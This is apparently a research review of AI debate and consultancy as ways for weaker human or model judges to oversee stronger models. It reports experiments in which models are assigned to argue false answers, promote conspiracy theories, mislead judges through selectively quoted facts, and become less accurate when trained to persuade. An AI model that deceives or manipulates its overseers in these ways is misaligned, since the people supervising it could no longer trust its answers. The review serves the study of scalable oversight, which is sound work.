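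| Conversation | Average confidence beforehand | Success, true answer | Success, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, last question | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first question | over 90% | 84% | 57% |
| Experiment 4, last question, GPT-5 | about 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Experiment 4, last question, human adviser | about 90% | 65% | 33% |

The gap for GPT-5 narrowly missed statistical significance. To get a clearer estimate, Jones and colleagues pooled, from all four experiments, 677 conversations with models. The estimated truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident and 17 points for those who began 90% confident.

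Nearly all of this difference came from people who started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated success of a false argument fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who started with the wrong answer, the success of a true argument fell only from 83% to 77%. An honest debater may therefore be able to persuade even a judge who is confident in the wrong answer.

These figures also show how accurate a judge would be with a single adviser. Let T be the adviser's rate of success with true answers and F its rate with false ones. If it defends each kind half the time, as in consultancy, the judge's accuracy is

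½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F)

In Experiment 1 this gives 47%, slightly worse than a coin flip. In Experiment 4 it gives about 58% with GPT-5 and 66% with human advisers. People did better with the less persuasive advisers, because those advisers were much worse at defending false answers.

Irving and Askell worried that experiments with human debaters would overstate the advantage of honesty because people are bad at lying, and the human results support this concern. When human advisers had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if their assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the rates were 56% and 43%. But the difference between how much being right helped humans and how much it helped models could be due to chance.

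### Where the advantage comes from

The advantage of true answers seems to depend on the arguments made for them, not just on how plausible the answers look. Experiment 3 showed some participants a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. On the first four questions, among participants who never learned the correct answers, conversations succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones, while hints succeeded 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones. Arguments may favor true answers because a person who understands a question can find the flaw in a false explanation.

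Some of the advantage of defending the truth came from models conceding when they had to defend a falsehood. They conceded in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. Without the concessions, the pooled advantage of 10 points falls just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence becomes stronger. GPT-5 never conceded, so honest debaters may get less of this help against newer models.

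Jones and colleagues raise another possibility, that models argue better for the answer they would have given unprompted, which on these questions was usually the correct one. When a model would have answered wrongly, the same tendency could favour the false answer.

### A quiz with a large apparent truth advantage

Jones and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work, including the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which the judge also heard an opponent. But some research without an opponent also appears to show that being right makes an AI much more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned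 money for persuading them. Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong.

Most of that 43-point gap would have existed even if Claude had said nothing. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. So if an adviser were randomly assigned an answer and stayed silent, people would still choose that answer about 70% of the time when it was true and 30% when it was false.

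Comparing advised quiz takers with those who worked alone gives a better measure of persuasion. Claude's true advice raised accuracy by 12.2 points, to 82.4%, and its false advice lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, to 55.1%. With an equal mix of the two, people were right about 69% of the time, no better than those who worked alone.

These numbers still show some sign of a truth advantage, because true advice had fewer people to convert. If advice only ever moved people towards the answer it supported, true advice corrected 12.2 of the 29.8 people in every hundred who would have been wrong without advice (41%), and false advice misled 15.1 of the 70.2 who would have been right (22%).

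This fits what Jones and colleagues found among confident participants, and it also explains why the results of their first experiment were so different. Many people knew the material in the quiz, so false advice often contradicted something they knew. The questions in Experiment 1 were puzzles on which people averaged 49%, and they had little idea how to answer the last one. Payment may also have made the quiz takers more careful, whereas Jones and colleagues offered no money for correct answers.

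AI debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone, so the unsure participants better indicate how a judge would respond to a single adviser. Feeling confident does not reliably protect a judge from error either. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

### What people learn from an adviser's mistakes

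A judge who cannot assess an argument might still learn which adviser to distrust. Jones and colleagues tested this by making some advisers right in all of the first four conversations and others wrong in all four. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often the adviser then succeeded on the last question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Previously always right | Previously always wrong |
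|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (participants unsure) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (participants unsure) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (participants confident) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (participants confident) | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback relied much less on an adviser that had misled them, but without feedback, an adviser's four earlier wrong answers made no measurable difference. In the last row, people followed the previously wrong adviser 48% of the time and the previously right one 38%, but this gap could be due to chance. Both advisers were defending a false answer on the last question, because Experiment 3 always ended with a question that the participant had answered correctly.

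Participants noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often than the always-right one, yet followed its advice just as readily. They also could not tell whether an unreliable adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. Their trust was high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed a failure.

Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude's false advice less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question, while their use of its true advice showed no clear change. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, compliance with its later advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. So people can sometimes provide their own feedback when they know enough to catch a falsehood.

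A judge who supervises an AI on questions that humans cannot check will rarely find out which answer was right. Even a reliable record of each debater's past accuracy would be of limited use if the protocol assigns sides at random, because a debater that argued for the wrong answer last time may be arguing for the right one now.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best-known success of AI persuasion is in weakening firmly held false beliefs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same researchers, replicated the result. They asked 2,193 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, and a model then argued against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 10.9 points in the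 first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated.

The researchers also removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Belief still fell by 9.1 points when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when the instructions presented the exchange as a debate with the AI. A single message tailored to the person's reasons worked nearly as well as a conversation, which matters because many debate judges only read a transcript. But when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

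These results show that evidence can move people who are confidently wrong, as the experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggest, but not that it moves them far enough to change a verdict. Only 16.5% of participants who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it in the first experiment, and 23.1% did in the second. Because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, *Just the Facts* does not show whether it would have been as persuasive arguing for the theory.

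Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both sides. Their participants named a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first three experiments, which used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, belief changed as follows:

| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
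|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

With the first two versions, the false side did about as well as the true side, and participants rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger. These were again people without a firm opinion, who started at about 55 on the scale. The averages hide that the true side produced more large shifts in opinion. With the safeguards removed, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for a theory moved 7% that far.

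Results for newer models were mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 was more effective when promoting conspiracy theories (23.2 points) than when opposing them (17.1), while Gemini 3 Pro was more effective when opposing them (25.3) than when promoting them (16.1). When told to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the false side's effect by about two thirds and left the true side's almost unchanged. An honest debater therefore seems to lose little by refusing to invent evidence. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's, apparently because it picked suggestive facts and left out their context. A debater can mislead in this way without ever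 stating a falsehood.

### More claims, but less accurate ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to persuade tends to make it less truthful, even if most of the persuasion comes from facts and arguments. They had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

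The most effective of eight prompts told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while a basic instruction to be persuasive moved it by 8.3. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this prompt and 78% under the others.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade a listener most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. By contrast, training the same models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

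Models probably became less accurate as they made more claims, and listeners did not penalise them for it. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. If debate judges also fail to penalise inaccuracy, training debaters to win could make them less accurate even though lying gives them no direct benefit.

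Making more claims also seems to be why AI out-persuades skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI.

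Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about equal persuasion. The topics were policy opinions with no correct answer, so neither Hackenburg study directly measures whether being right helps a persuader. But both suggest that a judge who hears only one persuader will not check its claims.

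### What an opponent would have to add

A second debater removes the advantage of saying more if the rules give both sides the same space. It can also supply the context that a misleading selection of facts leaves out. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief from about 55 to 69, and a second conversation that rebutted its false claims then lowered belief to 49. But the researchers had told participants that the first model misled them, and that model could not reply. They also did not test a false rebuttal of a true argument. Stoeckel and colleagues found that false corrections worked about as well as correct ones among social media bystanders.

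A strong rebuttal is not enough if both sides can produce one. Suppose the first speaker persuades 80% of unsure judges whether it is right or wrong, as in Experiment 1. An honest opponent then wins back a share *a* of the judges whom a liar persuaded, and a dishonest opponent wins back a share *b* of those persuaded by the truth. If each order is equally common, the judges' accuracy is

½ + 0.4(*a* − *b*)

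With *a* at 60% and *b* at 40%, accuracy is 58%. If *b* falls to 10%, accuracy rises to 70%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the opponent's rebuttals have no effect on accuracy, however many minds they change.

To make *a* larger than *b*, the honest debater has to give an unsure judge a reason they can use to test the argument, which the confidently correct participants already had. In one puzzle used by Jones and colleagues, participants had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. To refute day 5, a debater only has to point out that a starter at half size on day 5 would reach full size on day 6. The judge can check that without trusting either debater, and a dishonest debater has no equally good argument against day 9. GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend the false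 answer.

The billiard-ball question is harder because it depends on the height of Mount Everest relative to the size of the Earth. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 sometimes got the scaled height badly wrong, even when they defended the true answer. Two debaters could give different figures with equal confidence, so the judge would need a source that both had to quote accurately.

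## Do judges pick the right answer when language models debate?

Judges usually pick the right answer when the debaters can quote from a text that the judges cannot read. When the judges can see everything the debaters can, debate helps less and sometimes not at all. The stronger results come from experiments in which both sides have to quote a source accurately, which was missing in the billiard-ball puzzle.

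### Two early failures

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired professional writers to argue for each question's correct answer and for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the text. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

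The judges were 194 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds with the story. On about half of the questions, most hurried readers had chosen the wrong answer and most careful readers had considered it the best alternative. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The quotations seemed to help, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further.

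Judges also slightly favored longer arguments and those with more quotations. An extra quotation made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, and ten extra words of argument made them about 1 point more likely. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so judges could not tell from length which answer was right.

In that experiment, the writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the other side's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes with the story. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the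 time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure, both groups were wrong on about 13% of questions. None of these differences was statistically significant.

These judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the arguments less than someone supervising a far more knowledgeable system would. Later experiments did not give judges access to the story.

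### How the hidden-story experiments work

Hiding the story creates an information asymmetry, meaning that the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, which also used QuALITY questions, a debate ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and gave each a probability.
2. The debaters, who had read the story, wrote opening statements at the same time.
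3. The judge commented or asked questions, and updated the probabilities.
4. The debaters replied in turn.
5. The judge and debaters repeated steps 3 and 4 until the judge chose to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score.

Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations from the story in yellow, so the judge knew they were genuine. Anthropic's researchers used the same basic design with models in place of people and called it "Hidden Passage QuALITY" (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*).

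Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also checked quotations automatically. When a model put words inside quotation tags, a program searched the story for them and marked the quotation as verified if it found an exact match and unverified otherwise. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

The check establishes that certain words are in the story, but not that the debater has interpreted them fairly. One question from the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. Both answers say the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, but the correct one says it is taking them to its masters and the wrong one says to bounty hunters.

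A judge who could not see the story would have to work from the writers' arguments and quotations:

- Both writers quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quotation is genuine, but it fits either answer.
- The writer defending the wrong answer argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and quotes a comparison of the passengers to "rabbits in a snare". This quotation is genuine too.
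- The writer defending the correct answer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is true, but no quotation can prove it, because a quotation can only show that something *is* in the text.
- The same side then quotes the ship as saying, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This gives the masters a motive that does not fit bounty hunters.

The last quotation is the most useful because it helps the judge choose between the answers. The dishonest side could still reply that the ship is lying, and the judge would then need more evidence from the story.

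### Results when judges cannot see the story

The table shows how often judges were right in the experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024). In the "no debaters" condition, judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Debaters | Judges | No debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
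| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 2023 experiment involved 19 people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. When people argued, judges picked the right answer more often with debate than with consultancy, a statistically significant difference of 10 percentage points (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, judges did not do measurably better with either method.

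When consultants defended the wrong answer, GPT-4 deceived the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people. Irving and Askell had expected people to be worse at lying than models. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the right answer (74%) than when it defended the wrong one (87%). GPT-4 also made poor use of the story in debates, where the two sides together quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 when people debated.

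Khan and colleagues used a newer model and had it draft 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Their 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. Letting judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to their accuracy in debates, although Irving and Askell's two informal trials had suggested it would.

The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for the model judge probably exaggerates how much an opponent helps. One of the New York University researchers says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which kept its accuracy close to chance. The rise in accuracy from 48% without debaters to 76% with them does not depend on this weak comparison.

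Judges still made mistakes that a better debate might have prevented. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, allowing more than one explanation for each mistake. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of error in debates was a weak case from the honest debater, usually due to poor quotations.

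### Missing evidence or better judgement?

A debate can help a judge by supplying facts the judge lacks or by helping the judge see through a misleading argument. The hidden-story design doesn't separate these two effects, and a judge could do well in it without evaluating any arguments. Suppose the honest debater finds a decisive quotation in 60% of debates, and the judge always recognises it. In the other 40%, the judge ignores the arguments and guesses, and is right half the time. This judge is right in 80% of all debates, about as often as the human judges in the 2023 experiment.

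Several results suggest that much of debate's benefit to judges comes from the quoted evidence. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, quotations raised accuracy but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately and together, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Letting debaters explain their quotations therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. When GPT-4 Turbo could read the story itself, it was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% after a debate.

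The amount of evidence revealed cannot fully explain how accurate judges are. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants revealed more of the story (5.8%) than human debaters did (3.5%), yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after those consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate opponent helps by quoting the passage that the other side would prefer to leave out. This is an advantage for oversight because an AI system may know many relevant facts that its supervisor does not.

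But the advantage depends on a source that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would be unable to tell. Their results therefore provide little evidence about disputes in which both sides agree on the facts but disagree about what follows from them.

Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in skill rather than in information. According to *nyu code debates update postmortem*, people who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from models that debated or acted as consultants. The researchers gave up after two pilots, mainly because the models were too bad at arguing for wrong answers.

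### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with models in every role. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters, whose only advantage was being more capable than most of the judges.

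With an article hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering alone. All four did better still when they could read the article themselves. The results for the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
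| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative because they suspect that Gemma was too weak to follow the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. On these tasks, judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where they hear one unreliable adviser, but that doesn't show that debate is better than having no adviser.

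Judges sometimes ruled for the wrong side because of their own faulty reasoning. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that the strongest judge had decided wrongly, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not take this into account.

Kenton and colleagues also had the stronger model defend the answer it would have chosen. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time. When the model acted as a consultant, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they caught its mistakes much more often, but they also rejected a few more of its correct answers.

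Those two changes can cancel out. If a model is right 84% of the time, a 5-point drop in judges' accuracy on its correct answers offsets a 26-point gain on its wrong ones. Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same even when a debate makes judges much better at noticing that a model is wrong.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. In February, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Model judges did at least as well when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible, and reading a debate made this worse.

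### Which mistakes a critic prevents

Three months later, the same two researchers and a colleague got better results with a different protocol. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer model solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, which is a second copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and the solution, so its difficulty is in checking them. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

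Under this protocol, the judge rules on a single solution and can make two separate mistakes: endorsing a wrong solution or rejecting a right one. In an ordinary debate, the judge chooses between opposite answers, so accepting the wrong one also means rejecting the right one. The researchers argue that endorsing a wrong solution is worse for training because it rewards flawed work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward from good work.

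They scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. For each kind of verdict, let *h* be the number of times the judge gives it correctly, *f* the number of times the judge gives it wrongly, and *m* the number of times the judge should have given it but did not. Then

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge endorses all 100, its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" verdicts but 0 for "incorrect" ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44.

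The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 100) compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution, for example by working through a case itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
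|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. A proposer's defence tends to make a judge more willing to agree, but the critic can counter this by pointing to something specific, such as an input on which the code fails.

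The pattern was different for Opus 4.5, which tended to reject correct solutions when it saw no arguments. Adding one message from the critic raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for correct solutions, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from listening. These judges also mostly stopped checking solutions once a critic had spoken, and instead summarised what each side said. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' shorter account, recommends testing for both problems before using debate to decide rewards.

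The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B. Scores with debate stayed about the same, but scores in consultancy, where there is no critic, rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The smaller judge's gain also depended partly on its instructions, and simpler ones reduced it to 7.3 points.

Five pairs provide only weak evidence for a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more. The judge's task is also easier than in the debates Irving and colleagues proposed, because both models argue for their own conclusions, which makes a critic's disagreement useful evidence in itself. The experiment did not test a critic that tries to make the judge reject a correct solution.

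Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' verdicts. Extra rounds had not helped model judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues either. It may be enough for one independent model to check the answer before the judge does.

Models may help judges more by cooperating than by debating. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for it. Weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But cooperation relies on both models trying to find the truth, while debate is meant to work even when one of them is not.

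### How far to trust a confident judge

Good calibration would let developers identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Michael and colleagues measured calibration by grouping verdicts with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap was 11 percentage points when people debated and 17 when people acted as consultants. When GPT-4 took these roles, the gaps were 16 points in debate and 17 in consultancy.

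The judges in this experiment had a strong reason to report their confidence honestly. If *p* was the probability they gave the correct answer and *t* the number of times they had extended the debate, their score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who was 90% sure scored about −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. In those three, they would have scored better by always answering 50% and stopping immediately, even though they chose the right answer at least 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this, and confident mistakes explain much of the rest.

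Even in debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues instead found that human judges in debates tended to be less confident than they should have been. This may be partly because their judges could not report more than 95% confidence. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident as a judge. It sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, yet remained more than 98% confident.

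Discarding uncertain verdicts considerably raised the human judges' accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and judges were right on 94% of them, compared with 88% overall. The discarded verdicts must therefore have been right about 77% of the time. For every 100 debates, discarding uncertain verdicts would reduce the number of wrong verdicts used in training from 12 to about 4, but would also remove about 27 right ones.

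If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, the honest debater's average reward rises from 0.76 to 0.88 per debate that counts. Training would then need more debates, but each verdict would be more likely to be correct. The remaining mistakes are ones the judge is confident about, so this filter doesn't protect against a debater that learns to cause them.

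## Can AI debate correct judges who start out wrong?

AI debate corrects some judges who start out wrong, but in two experiments that tested this with people, most such judges stayed wrong. Debate more clearly helped judges who started out right, because far fewer of them abandoned the correct answer after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The hidden-story experiments could show little of either effect, since their judges knew nothing about the stories and mostly started with close to 50% confidence.

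### COVID-19 claims and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges decided whether claims were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. Each judge gave an answer, questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers gave it web sources to cite, including misinformation that supported the false side, but the judges saw only its arguments.

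| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's final 10-point lead over consultancy is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from mainstream judges, whom the consultant made less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

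The sceptical judges began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so being sceptical about the pandemic did not make a judge wrong about a particular claim. For example, someone who distrusts masks will readily accept the true claim about cloth masks. Testing whether debate corrects mistakes therefore requires looking at each judge's first answer to each claim, as well as the judge's general outlook.

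The way the debate judges were chosen also favoured debate. All the judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only slightly higher, which suggests they knew little more about the claims, but they may still have been better at weighing arguments.

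Debate also improved judges' calibration, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335.

The published version of the study adds human judges of climate claims and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the 4% figure is presumably for climate claims. An earlier test on climate claims used only model judges. It included 146 true claims and 37 false ones, so a judge could have scored about 80% by calling every claim true.

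### Technologies that few people know about

Carro and colleagues picked subjects on which people were likely to have weak beliefs, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror molecules and exascale computers. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have, or have not, built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up.

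Participants then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, or questioned a single consultant. The dishonest debater had to keep to the false general belief. In the aircraft debate, it argued that nobody can ban something that does not exist, while its opponent cited Concorde's commercial service.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 debate judges and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 consultancy judges. Only the rise was statistically significant. These results don't establish that debate worked better than consultancy, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another can differ only by chance. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for their human judges.

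A rough calculation from the study's counts puts the two groups' final accuracies 8.9 points apart, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Their changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, with a margin of about 17. The evidence that debate produced a larger improvement is therefore borderline, even before correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

The debate group's low start makes that improvement harder to interpret. About 49% of the debate judges held the false general belief, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges, which explains part of the initial 10-point gap. Some of the rest may have been unlucky guessing. People who guess badly once tend to do better on a second guess, even if they read nothing in between, and neither experiment reports a group that answered twice without hearing any arguments. The debate judges also earned more, averaging £16.93 an hour against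 £11.48 for the consultancy judges.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is less than eight points above chance, which is within its margin of error of about 10 points. In the same paper, another 232 people read debates of this kind and answered again before discussing them with others. Including them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This larger group started near chance and ended clearly above it, although it gained 10 points instead of 16.

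At 58.6%, an honest debater's average reward would be only 0.17 per debate, compared with 0.76 in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges saw verified quotations. Without such quotations, the honest debater here could mention Concorde but could not prove that it had flown.

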